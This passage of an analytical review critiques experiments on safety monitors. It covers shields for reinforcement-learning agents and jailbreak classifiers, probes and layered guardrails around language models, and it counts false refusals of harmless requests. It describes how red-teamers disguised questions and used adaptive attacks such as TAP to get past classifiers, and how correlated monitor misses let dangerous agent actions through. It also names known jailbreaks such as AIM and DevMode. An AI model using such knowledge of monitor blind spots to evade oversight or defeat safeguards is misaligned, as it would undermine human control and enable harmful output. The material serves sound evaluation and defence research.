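| Monitor, proposal recorded, penalty for overrides | 73.1% | 46.0% | 148 | 415 |
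| Monitor, executed action recorded | 2.3% | 0.0% | 90 | 133 |

Among agents trained with the monitor and no penalty for overrides, success fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers removed the monitor. Among agents trained with the penalty, it fell from 73% to 46%. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on a monitor, and that any training with one carries this risk.

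They also write that only monitored training can produce dependence, but their test for dependence is a large drop in performance without the monitor, and the top row of the table shows such a drop in agents trained without it. Those agents can't have learned to depend on the monitor, yet their success fell by 46.8 points when it was absent, because the monitor helps a poorly performing agent however it was trained. The drop for agents trained with the monitor was 57.9 points. Only the difference, about 11 points, is an interaction between the monitor and the training, so roughly four fifths of the 57.9-point drop would have appeared without monitored training.

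With the monitor switched off, the agents that had trained with it broke the speed limit on about 84% of their steps, compared with 45% for the agents that had trained without one. The agents trained with the monitor also flew faster, though they docked slightly more often.

The results happen to show how much luck can affect these figures. Hamilton and colleagues list a group of ten unmonitored PPO agents beside each of the four monitors, and they describe no difference in how the four groups were trained. Without a monitor, the groups docked in 20%, 27%, 37% and 47% of runs. Randomness in training alone can apparently shift a ten-agent average by more than 25 points. The gap between 34% and 27% in the table is therefore uninformative. The drop from 92% to 34% is much more reliable because it compares the same ten agents in two conditions. The drop from 73% to 46% also compares the same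 agents, but another ten could easily have shown a much smaller drop.

Hamilton and colleagues may be right that only some seeds became dependent, but the larger spread they cite doesn't show it. The published "±" figures for success equal √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the average success rate, as they must for any set of yes-or-no results with that average. An average of 34% comes with ±47% whether every agent docks a third of the time or a few always dock and the rest never do.

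### Success without safety

Results were more encouraging on the three-dimensional task. PPO agents trained with the same type of monitor and a penalty for overrides succeeded in 89% of runs with the monitor on and 92% with it off. They broke the limit on only about one step per run. Agents trained without the penalty succeeded in only 50% of runs with the monitor on and 44% with it off, while breaking the limit on about 152 of 215 steps.

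When the monitor was on, it overrode the penalized agents only about once in a thousand runs. This is odd because the monitor changes nothing before its first override, so these agents should have broken the limit about once per run whether it was on or off. Either the monitor missed small violations or the two counts used slightly different limits. The study doesn't report violations with the monitor on, which is the only important gap in its design.

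Success rates can completely hide an agent's dependence on the monitor. In the two-dimensional task, agents trained with a monitor that used a precomputed safe region and handed control to the fallback docked in 85% of runs with the monitor on and 83% with it off, even when training included no penalty for overrides. But with the monitor off, they broke the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs with the monitor off and broke the limit on only about one step per run. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this monitor as the least likely to create dependence, which fits the results with the penalty much better than those without it.

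The size of the penalty probably matters as well. In the docking tasks, each override subtracted 0.001 points, while each step over the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1 in the setup that penalized violations directly. An agent that triggered 108 overrides in a run, the average for the penalized agents in the table above, would lose only about 0.11 points from a total of around 2, so it had little incentive to rely less on the monitor. This also complicates the study's finding that agents with no monitor and a penalty for violations were consistently among the best, because those agents also lost about a hundred times more points per mistake than the monitored agents. The researchers left the effect of penalty size for future work.

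A monitor can make a good policy look bad. In three-dimensional docking, one of the projection monitors overrode the agent on essentially every step. Agents trained with the violation penalty succeeded in 80% of runs with the monitor off and 3% with it on. Anyone who tested only the combined system would have concluded that the policy could not dock.

The pendulum experiment is the clearest case of learned dependence. Breaking the safety rule ends the run, so an agent that lasts the full 200 steps has stayed safe. Agents trained without a monitor nearly always lasted 200 steps without one. PPO agents trained on the executed actions also lasted 200 steps with the monitor on, but averaged only 65 with it off. Because the agents trained without a monitor rarely needed one, the monitor's general usefulness can't explain this drop.

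Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. The evidence for this is weak, because the SAC agents' best success rate in any docking test was 11%, which left little room for it to fall. The researchers had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind. SAC agents also often earned far less total reward without the monitor. In one two-dimensional test, their average fell from 0.5 to −49.

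### Taking the monitor away gradually

If abrupt removal is a problem, one could give the policy time to adjust. Carr, Junges and colleagues tried this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), using six small grid worlds where the agent has incomplete information. In one, it must cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. Their shield tracks every position the agent might be in and masks any action that could lead to disaster from any of them.

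The experiments compared agents that had no shield, agents that kept the shield throughout, agents that lost it suddenly after 1,000 episodes and agents that lost it gradually. For gradual removal, the probability of applying the shield fell from one towards zero. An episode can contain at most one violation. The counts below are averages over the six worlds for REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm.

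| Shield during 5,000 training episodes | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield suddenly led to many violations, as expected from masking. The shield allowed none while it was on, so all 1,867 must have come in the last 4,000 episodes. That is 47% of those episodes, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. Early protection helped somewhat, but the agents still had to learn about many forbidden actions by taking them.

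Gradual removal did far better. The agent could sometimes try a forbidden action and experience the consequences, while the shield still blocked most of its mistakes. The 27 violations during learning make the policy look safer than it was, because the shield was preventing others for part of that time. The 5 violations afterwards are better evidence of the policy's own safety, provided that the shield had been completely removed by then.

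Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after they lost the shield, so the experiment shows how well a policy can adapt to losing its monitor. Hamilton and colleagues instead measured what a finished policy does when the monitor is removed. Carr and colleagues also didn't test agents that trained without the shield and received one afterwards, so we can't separate dependence learned in training from the shield's ordinary usefulness, which accounted for more of the effect in the docking experiment. Their experiment also had no constrained-optimization baseline, only agents that lost reward for bad outcomes.

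Carr and colleagues included a control that most studies lack. A shield needs information about the environment, and that information alone might help an agent do better. They therefore gave some agents the list of positions they might be in but left every action available. These agents learned faster than agents without the list but more slowly than shielded agents, and they still made unsafe choices. Blocking actions therefore had a benefit beyond that of the information.

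An agent that acts at random shows what the shield can do with no help from a policy. In the trap maze, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield on, it wandered for about 47 steps and reached the goal. In another world, where the agent has to get past a faster robot, the shield raised a random agent's chance of escape from about 1% to only 8%, because the shield rarely had anything to block. Trained agents also gained little from the shield there.

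### A policy that stayed safe for 200 steps

A monitor can also be added to a policy that was trained without one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) trained a neural network to drive a cart slowly to the right while balancing a pole on it. The pole must not lean more than 0.15 radians (about nine degrees). At deployment, a monitor called a shield simulates each proposed action and allows it only if a fallback controller could then bring the cart and pole back to a stable position.

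In tests of 200 steps, the same length as its training runs, the network was perfectly safe without the monitor and travelled further than with it. An evaluator who ran only these tests would conclude that the monitor reduced the distance travelled without improving safety.

Bastani then ran the same network for 1,000 steps. Its safety score was essentially zero on its own and still 100% with the shield. The longer run was the only change, and it raised the monitor's marginal contribution from zero to nearly 100 percentage points.

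The score for the longer runs seems too low. Bastani defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen moment of a run is safe. If the first 200 steps were safe, as the shorter test suggests, the score should be at least about 20%. The score may instead count whole runs. Either way, the unshielded policy failed in a condition that its original test had not covered.

Bastani also tested the fallback separately. It combines a learned recovery policy, which brings the moving cart to rest, with a simple controller that keeps it balanced there. Without the recovery policy, the system was just as safe but barely moved, because the shield could allow only actions that kept the cart very close to rest. The recovery policy therefore greatly improved performance but added almost nothing to measured safety.

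These experiments cover a policy trained without a monitor and tested with and without one, which is the half of the two-by-two design that the shield-removal study leaves incomplete. They include no policy trained with the shield, so they can't show whether shielded training would have made the policy dependent on the shield or prevented the late failure. Bastani's baselines were the bare policy and the reduced shield, and did not include a constrained learning method.

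### Recent experiments with filters in training

In 2025, Oh and colleagues tested their theorem about perfect filters on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robots and courses. In one, a small car must reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it earns reward for following a circle at high speed inside a walled square. They ran each method with five seeds.

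One of their filters simulates whether the car could still reach a safe state, such as a complete stop, and it let no violations through on either task. The other uses a neural network's estimate of danger and let some through, though fewer than agents without a filter committed. Policies trained with either filter ended up with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the simulation filter also made learning much faster. The researchers think this is probably because seeking reward there means driving fast near a wall, so blocking unsafe moves left more useful experience to learn from.

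This supports the claim that a good filter need not reduce performance. It provides very little evidence about the safety of the filtered policies themselves, because the main comparison again tested policies trained with a filter only with one running, and baselines trained without a filter only without one. The theorem gives no reason to expect the policies trained with a filter to be safe without one.

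One baseline used ordinary SAC, and its only safety measure was that a violation ended the run and cut off future reward. Its total number of violations rose at first and then levelled off, so the policy was learning to avoid them without a filter. Testing a policy trained with the filter after switching the filter off could show whether it avoids violations equally well, or still attempts unsafe actions because the filter always prevented their consequences during training.

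In *Learning When to Act*, a 2026 study of controllers that time their own updates, the monitor appears to act mostly during training. It overrides an action if it predicts that the system will leave its safe range, and each override carries a heavy penalty. By the end of training, it rarely intervened. On the cart-pole task it overrode 0.04% of the best controller's steps, and controllers trained with SAC on three simpler systems triggered no overrides.

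Yet removing the override and its penalty clearly worsened performance. As the previous section noted, the pendulum and cart-pole controllers in *Learning When to Act* had to update much more often. So did the controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane: its average interval between updates fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds. By the researchers' measure, the drone also strayed about three times as far from its target position, and the cart about twice as far.

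This ablation appears to have removed the monitor from training as well as testing, so it doesn't measure how much a policy trained with the monitor still depends on it. The override rate allows a fairly good guess. A test run lasts 50 seconds, or about 160 updates on the cart-pole task. At an override rate of 0.04%, a hundred runs would contain six or seven overrides, so at least 93 of them would have gone the same way without the monitor. Most of the benefit must therefore have come through training. The monitor or its penalty deserves credit for helping to make a better policy, but that policy then chose nearly all the actions.

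The guess holds only for the conditions of the test. When the researchers cut the cart-pole system's mass by 30% without changing the controller or the monitor, overrides rose to 13.9% of steps and the average interval fell by 37%, though every run still finished safely. The monitor had looked almost redundant under normal conditions, but it now intervened often. Bastani's shield similarly became essential when the runs got longer. Training on a range of masses removed the problem with little drawback, so here a change to the policy could do part of the monitor's job.

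### Constrained baselines without a monitor

The usual alternative to a shield is *constrained optimization*, which builds safety into the policy's training objective. Oh and colleagues compared their filters with a well-known version, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximizes reward while keeping the expected amount of violation below a set limit. A policy that stays within the limit can therefore still break the rule occasionally.

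CPO, which had no monitor at run time, had the most violations of any method on the goal task and the second most on the circle task, while the simulation filter had none. The comparison shows that a valid filter prevents violations during learning, which is very useful when training a real robot. It doesn't show that filtered training produces a safer policy than CPO does. Testing that would require running the finished CPO policy with the same filter and the filter-trained policy without it.

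The total amount of training was not quite equal either. Every method got the same number of steps to learn its task, but the filter had to be trained beforehand. The violation counts cover only the task training, and a network that learns to recognize danger in a simulator presumably sees many simulated failures first. That is acceptable if the simulator takes little compute and one filter serves many tasks, but the result of zero violations is less impressive once the filter's own training is included.

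*Learning When to Act* compares its controllers with a *Lagrangian* method, which uses a penalty and adjusts its weight during training according to how well the policy respects the limit. Both methods use the same prediction of danger, so the comparison isolates the difference between an override and a penalty better than most. On the three simpler systems, the Lagrangian controllers' intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than the monitored controllers'. On the vertical-plane drone, up to 35.4% of the best Lagrangian controllers' steps were violations, while the monitored controllers had none by construction.

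We can't rank the policies by that zero, since the same override would have given the Lagrangian controllers a zero too. The gap in intervals is more informative, because a monitor doesn't guarantee long intervals. Even there, the Lagrangian results warrant some caution. The final pendulum controllers averaged 43% violations with a spread of 49 points over three seeds, so some training runs must have gone far worse than others.

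The outcome was quite different for the hardest system in the study, a drone free to move in three dimensions. The researchers trained its controllers with SAC. The monitored controller reached an average interval of 0.302 seconds with no overrides. The Lagrangian controller, which had no monitor, reached about 0.311 seconds with no violations. Removing the override and its penalty from the monitored method left the interval at about 0.310 seconds, though the drone tilted roughly twice as much by the researchers' measure.

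The monitor's formal safety guarantee did not hold for this drone. At the shortest update interval the system allowed, the fallback controller was unstable in the researchers' simplified model, so a long intervention might have made things worse. The policy never needed one in the tests. Any safety the monitored drone had under those conditions came from the policy and its training, and the Lagrangian method achieved about the same level of safety.

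Of these studies, only Hamilton and colleagues' added a monitor to agents trained with a penalty for safety violations. That penalty is simpler than CPO or a Lagrangian method, but the comparison is fair to these agents because they ran both with and without the monitor. In the two-dimensional docking test tabulated earlier, they succeeded in 91% of runs with the monitor and 93% without it, and they triggered fewer than one override per run.

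## Jailbreak defenses: what component tests credit to the model and to the classifiers

Researchers can switch off a chatbot's classifiers as easily as they can switch off a simulated robot's shield, then rerun the same prompts. But people or programs write jailbreak prompts to beat a particular system, so that system's defenses influence which prompts end up in the test.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a component test. The company invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by an input classifier and an output classifier. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method of extracting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then ran a random 10% of the participants' prompts through several versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored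 at least half as high for harmful detail as answers from a *helpful-only* model, which developers train to be helpful but not to refuse.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no classifiers | about 16% | |
| Safety-trained model, no classifiers | about 14% | −2 |
| Safety-trained model, input classifier | 2% | −12 |
| Safety-trained model, both classifiers | 0.5% | −1.5 |

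The researchers conclude that classifiers protect much better than safety training alone. On these prompts they clearly did, accounting for 13.5 of the 15.5 points. But the table covers only four of the eight possible combinations of two models and two classifiers that can each be on or off.

### The missing combinations

The most important gap is the matched baseline for safety training, which is the helpful-only model behind both classifiers.

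The published figures put rough limits on the answer. An input classifier's decision depends only on the prompt, so it blocks the same prompts whichever model is behind it. If every prompt that works on the safety-trained model also works on the helpful-only one, attacks on the helpful-only model with the input classifier on would succeed between 2% and 4% of the time. The lower figure is the success rate against the safety-trained model with the same classifier. The upper figure assumes the classifier blocks none of the attacks that training had stopped, which adds 2 points. If the output classifier makes the same decisions on both models' answers to the shared prompts, the missing figure is between 0.5% and 2.5%.

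The published results are consistent with safety training stopping anywhere between none and four-fifths of the attacks that get past the classifiers.

The split between the two classifiers is even less certain, because the researchers added the input classifier first. It removed 12 points, and the output classifier might have removed anywhere from none to all of those without it. Alone, the output classifier would have left a success rate between 0.5% and 12.5%, so if it had been added first, it would have been credited with 1.5 to 13.5 points. The paper describes the output classifier as stopping many common jailbreaks and the input classifier as catching attempts to get around the output classifier, which suggests that they overlap a good deal. A Shapley division would need success rates for all eight combinations of the model's training and the two classifiers.

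Testing every combination is feasible for a small system, but it doesn't help if the grader is wrong. The student project *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested all 48 combinations of four safety instructions and three filter settings around one small model. The same classifier blocked responses and graded the results. One setting substituted a refusal for every response the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be harmful, yet the measured success rate of jailbreak prompts fell only from 98% to 90%. Those measured successes must include many exchanges in which the user received only a refusal, probably because the classifier reads the prompt together with the response. Abdulkadir acknowledges that using one classifier for both jobs biases the results.

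### Where the attack prompts came from

The 16% starting figure in Anthropic's test is surprisingly low for a model with no training to refuse. The researchers attribute it to participants who changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Even a full answer to an altered question may not contain the forbidden information. Most of these prompts would therefore have failed against any model, and no defense could have lowered the figure by more than 16 percentage points.

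The participants also knew how the system was built and could see what it blocked, so they wrote their prompts with both the classifiers and the trained model in mind. Someone who asks a forbidden question directly and is refused will try something else. The sample therefore probably has fewer direct requests, which safety training handles best, than an ordinary sample of misuse would.

The paper's second test selected attacks differently. The researchers collected attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions from published jailbreaks, internal testing and automatic rewriting, then discarded any that failed on a helpful-only model. They tested 5,681 attacks of kinds the classifiers had not seen in training. Attack success fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5% with new classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the lower figure as 4.4%.

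In the first test, 14% of attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model, while in the second, the safety-trained model blocked only 14%. This gap nearly disappears once both tests are limited to attacks that work on a helpful-only model, so the headline figures overstate how much safer the first model was.

| | Red-team sample | Filtered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the helpful-only model | about 16% | close to 100%, by selection |
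| Success on the safety-trained model | about 14% | 86% |
| Success with both classifiers added | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of working attacks that training stopped | about 13% | about 14% |
| Share of the remainder that the classifiers stopped | 96% | 95% |

The tests agree even though they used different classifiers, questions and grading rules, which supports the claim that the classifiers stopped most jailbreaks that got past training. Both collections consist largely of attempts to get around safeguards, and published jailbreaks usually become known because they worked on safety-trained models. The results therefore don't show that training stops only one harmful request in seven or eight.

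Safety training looks much more effective when harmful requests are undisguised. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared attacks on six models, using undisguised harmful requests as a baseline. With five tries per request, these succeeded 58% of the time on Vicuna, an older open model, and 5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a perfect classifier to Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore lower the success rate on that test by at most 5 percentage points. The credit each component gets depends heavily on the mix of disguised and undisguised requests.

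### A newer classifier around a newer model

The January 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares the older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one that saw only answers, with an "exchange" classifier that sees both. Paid testers attacked each system with eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as a serious failure if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. The paper also reports on two systems that use exchange classifiers but need less compute.

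| System | Model it guarded | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The main comparison is between the first two rows. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. But the guarded model changed along with the classifier, so either change could explain the lower failure rate.

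According to a footnote, the 2025 paper showed that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers, so replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Opus 4 probably makes little difference to the result.

The 2025 evidence is too weak to support this argument. It shows that safety training removed only 2 points when there were no classifiers, but the successor compares two models behind classifiers. The effect of safety training in that setting is unknown because the researchers never ran the helpful-only model with classifiers. As calculated above, training might stop anywhere from none to four fifths of the attacks that get past both classifiers.

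Classifiers can account for most of a fall from 14% to 0.5% even if the model changes the number of remaining failures by a factor of two. To explain the whole difference between the first two systems, Opus 4 would have to stop about 53% of the attacks that got past the classifiers and worked on Sonnet 3.7. If it stopped only an extra 13%, the share that safety training stopped in the 2025 red-team sample, the ratio between the systems would still be about 1.8. The footnote could well be right, but the 2025 test doesn't establish whether it is.

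Without classifiers, attack success rates often differ between models by more than a factor of two. In Luo and Han's tests, one attack succeeded on 87% of the harmful goals against GPT-4o and 12% against Claude Sonnet 4. Another succeeded on 2% against Llama 2 and 100% against Llama 3. It is therefore risky to assume that the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 is small, although these figures don't measure it.

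The change of model could also have put the newer exchange classifier at a disadvantage. A more capable model may give better answers to a disguised question, and an answer counts as a failure only if it is detailed enough. Anthropic's researchers found that two attacks cut Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. If Sonnet 3.7 lost more of its ability under attack, the comparison would understate the exchange classifier's advantage. Testing the older classifiers with Opus 4 would have separated the model's effect from the classifier's.

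The classifiers differed in size as well as in their input. The older system used a smaller model to judge answers, while the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 and made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run. The 2025 paper found that larger classifiers were more robust, so some of the improvement may come from size.

### Thirteen failures against two

Even if the footnote is right, the data are too sparse to show that the exchange classifier is better. The failure rates differ by a factor of about 2.1 (the paper's own summary gives 2.2). For counts this small, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the number of failures, and the hundreds of thousands of queries do little to reduce it. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

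√(1/13 + 1/2) ≈ 0.76.

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 9, so the older system's failure rate might be anywhere from half to nine times the exchange system's. An exact calculation, which is more reliable when one group has only two failures, raises the upper end to about 19. If the systems were equally robust and had 15 failures between them, the exchange system would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

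These intervals assume that failures are independent, so they understate the uncertainty if one skilled tester finds several related attacks. The query counts include only testers for whom the classifier refused more than 5% of queries. This rule excludes people who were using the free access for something else, but it makes the number of queries depend partly on the classifier under test.

Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. The older system's failure rate was about 2.3 times as high, with an interval of roughly 1.0 to 5.6, which is better evidence that something improved. However, all three newer systems guarded newer models than Sonnet 3.7, so the combined result doesn't show how much of any improvement came from the model and how much from the classifier. For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions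 and gave testers sample questions with grading guides.

The production system had the lowest measured failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure, which can't establish that the system is the most robust of the four. Its 95% interval extends to about 0.028 failures per 1,000 queries, above the older system's measured rate. Anthropic's summary for general readers states that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half, but doesn't mention the uncertainty or the change of model.

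*Constitutional Classifiers++* also includes a better-matched test, though it addresses a different question. The researchers ran several newer classifiers on the same set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attacks, with each classifier set to a 0.1% refusal rate. Because every classifier judged the same answers, differences between models couldn't affect the ranking. The best result came from averaging the scores of a small external classifier and a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the guarded model as it writes. The test didn't include the older pair of classifiers.

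The probe also makes the policy and the monitor harder to separate. It reads the guarded model's internal state, so replacing the model generally requires training a new probe. The production system around Sonnet 4.5 uses such a probe, so nobody can put exactly the same monitor around Sonnet 3.7.

### Weakly protected models as test beds

A monitor's effect is easier to measure when the model it guards refuses very little. For *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose three models with weak protection of their own: ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Their monitor checks prompts against known jailbreaks and summaries of jailbreak research, then checks the model's answers. With ChatGLM3-6B, it detected 93.9% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.0% for the best competing guardrail.

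The monitor's contribution is easier to see when it is paired with a weak model, because a strong model could leave it little to stop. A weak model also produces more of the harmful answers that the researchers need to test the output check.

Since some of the detected prompts would have failed anyway, Chang and colleagues ran a second analysis on only the prompts that got harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B. The two checks together missed 11.5% of these attacks, up from 6.1% in the first analysis. The prompt check alone missed 13.7%, and the output check caught about a sixth of those. As in Anthropic's table, the output check came second, so it could be credited only with catching attacks that the first check had missed.

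Testing a monitor with a weak model can't show whether it stops the attacks that would succeed against a stronger one. In one small comparison, GuardrailAgent was better at detecting two attacks that newer models already resist than one that still works on them. It detected every example of AIM and DevMode, two older jailbreaks. In Luo and Han's tests, these succeeded on 99% to 100% of goals with Vicuna but on none with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, so detecting them would prevent almost nothing with the newer models. GuardrailAgent's detection rates for TAP, an automated attack, were 78% to 91%. TAP still succeeded on 36% of goals with GPT-4o and 17% with Claude Sonnet 4 when Luo and Han allowed 80 queries per goal.

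Luo and Han also used weaker models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, for their main tests of defenses, because higher attack success rates make differences easier to see. They then tested the defenses on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and report that the defenses worked there too. This order makes sense if money is limited, since researchers can use the weak models to help choose a defense and then check whether it is still useful on current ones.

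Another option is to test one defense around many models. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests one with 33 models and finds that the average harmfulness score of responses to malicious prompts fell from 6.65 to 4.48 out of 10. The average depends less on one convenient choice of model, but a developer who uses a single model needs that model's result. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* uses a fixed agent, which allows a fair ranking of guardrails, though perhaps only for that agent.

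The other November paper shows that a defense's benefit on one model can be a poor guide to its benefit on another. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested a defense that adjusts a model's internal calculations as it writes. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of attacks stopped from 38.1% to 97.0%. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which already stopped 95.0% without it, the defense added only 0.6 percentage points. Room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B stopped only 66.7% of attacks on its own and the defense raised that by less than 2 points.

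### Ablations that count false refusals

TERM works inside the model, without a separate classifier. As the answer grows, TERM measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text, compares this with the level while the model was reading the prompt, and adds up the differences. When the accumulated signal is strong, TERM scales back or even reverses part of the model's internal calculation. The trained weights don't change, so TERM acts more like a monitor than a change to the policy.

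Dang and colleagues removed four parts one at a time and measured how many attacks the system stopped and how many harmless requests it refused. The harmless requests came from two collections of prompts that sound sensitive but are safe to answer.

| Version, on Llama 3.1 8B | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 38.1% | 5.6% |
| Full defense | 97.0% | 1.4% |
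| Without accumulation over time | 94.0% | 83.4% |
| Without the comparison with the prompt | 93.7% | 77.8% |
| Without adjustment for scale | 40.9% | 4.6% |
| Without reversal of the calculation | 41.7% | 3.3% |

Removing either accumulation or the comparison with the prompt makes the defense almost unusable, because it then refuses around four in five of these harmless requests. An evaluator who looked only at attacks would probably conclude that these two parts barely matter, since removing either lowers performance against attacks by only about 3 points. They let the defense tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The other two parts make it strong enough to work, and if either is removed, it stops hardly more attacks than the undefended model.

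When parts of the defense are removed one at a time, the four drops in attacks stopped add up to about 118 points, twice the full defense's gain of 59. This method overcounts here because the parts depend on each other, so each of the two parts that provide strength could get credit for nearly the whole gain.

The ablations may exaggerate how essential the other two parts are. For example, without the comparison with the prompt, the signal is probably high for nearly every request, and a higher threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. A fair test would be to retune each reduced version, then compare their attack success at the same false refusal rate.

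Anthropic's 2025 component test has no column for false refusals. The prototype that participants attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Refusing 44% of requests at random would have cut attack success from 14% to about 8%, so the system must have distinguished attacks from ordinary requests to reach 0.5%. But the table doesn't show which classifier caused most of the false refusals, and the input classifier may have achieved its 12-point reduction in attack success by also refusing many harmless requests.

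The paper's later classifiers are better evidence that robustness doesn't require so many refusals. An improved version had a lower attack success rate than the prototype on the same sample of prompts, and its false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. However, the participants had not designed their prompts to beat that version, so it may have looked stronger than it was.

For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the researchers measured the model's refusals and the classifiers' refusals separately. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations, the model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% that the model would have answered, so the classifiers caused nearly half of all refusals. On a random sample of Claude.ai traffic, they raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

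Anthropic's summary of the successor uses that last figure as the baseline for a less careful comparison, reporting that refusals on harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is for classifiers that screened only for chemical-weapons content, while the production system also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. In the successor paper's table, the older design, rebuilt for that wider range, refused 0.073% of production traffic. That is a closer baseline, and the production system's 0.050% is about 32% below it.

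## Layered safeguards tested under adaptive attack

The tests of Anthropic's classifiers mostly ran recorded prompts through different versions of a system. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker instead optimizes prompts against the defense being tested. Adaptive attacks matter most when a developer stacks several safeguards, because the attacker can search for prompts that get past all of them.

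*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual argument for stacking safeguards. If layers fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. Independence would also make credit easy to assign, because each layer would stop the same proportion of the attacks that reached it, with or without the others.

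### Why failure rates don't multiply

Layers often miss the same attacks. For two layers that judge the same input and have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two 10% layers, this comes to 1% + ρ × 9%. If ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of attacks, more than five times the product. If ρ is 1, the pair misses 10% and the second layer adds nothing. Each layer has the same score on its own in every case, so separate tests can't distinguish a second layer that stops nine tenths of the remaining attacks from one that stops none.

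Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found both high and low correlations between the misses of monitors for agents. Two language models acting as monitors each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when paired with one of those models, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Pairing models from different companies helped little.

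Monitors that work in different ways therefore seem more likely to complement each other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly reports that its probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other.

Yang also shows that a monitor's score on its own can be a poor guide to what it adds to other monitors. Extra rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a stack of three language-model monitors had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of the actions the stack had missed, even though it missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself. A monitor's credit also depends on whether falling back to a human counts as a catch. One monitor that often referred actions to a human had a miss rate of 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't.

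No attacker adapted to the monitors in Yang's test, and someone who knew the rules could avoid them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection they were not designed for.

### Three quantities for one stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards under adaptive attack. They put the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training, then repeated the study with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. They used an automated attack to try to obtain 100 harmful behaviors from each version of the system. They ran it three times with different random seeds, so most figures are based on 300 attempts.

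The safeguards were:

- a *guard model*, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers
- a *likelihood filter*, which blocks text that the guarded model finds improbable
- a *token-anomaly check*, which looks for unusual text without using a model
- two linear probes, one reading the guarded model's activations at a middle layer and the other at an early layer
- a *refusal-priming prompt*, an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
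- a *copy vote*, which runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority, whether that majority refused or complied.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that researchers often confuse. *Behavior-level co-vulnerability* is the extent to which the same harmful behaviors get past two safeguards when the attacker can write a different prompt for each. *Prompt-level co-failure* is the extent to which two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which the formula above describes. The *assembled-stack residual* is the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker targets the whole stack.

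None of these predicts another. Suppose one prompt gets a behavior past safeguard A but not B, and another gets it past B but not A. The behavior can get past each safeguard separately, but a third prompt that gets it past both may or may not exist. The safeguards also run in sequence, and some change the input to the next, so the stack may respond to a prompt differently than any single safeguard would.

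### One safeguard with most of the credit

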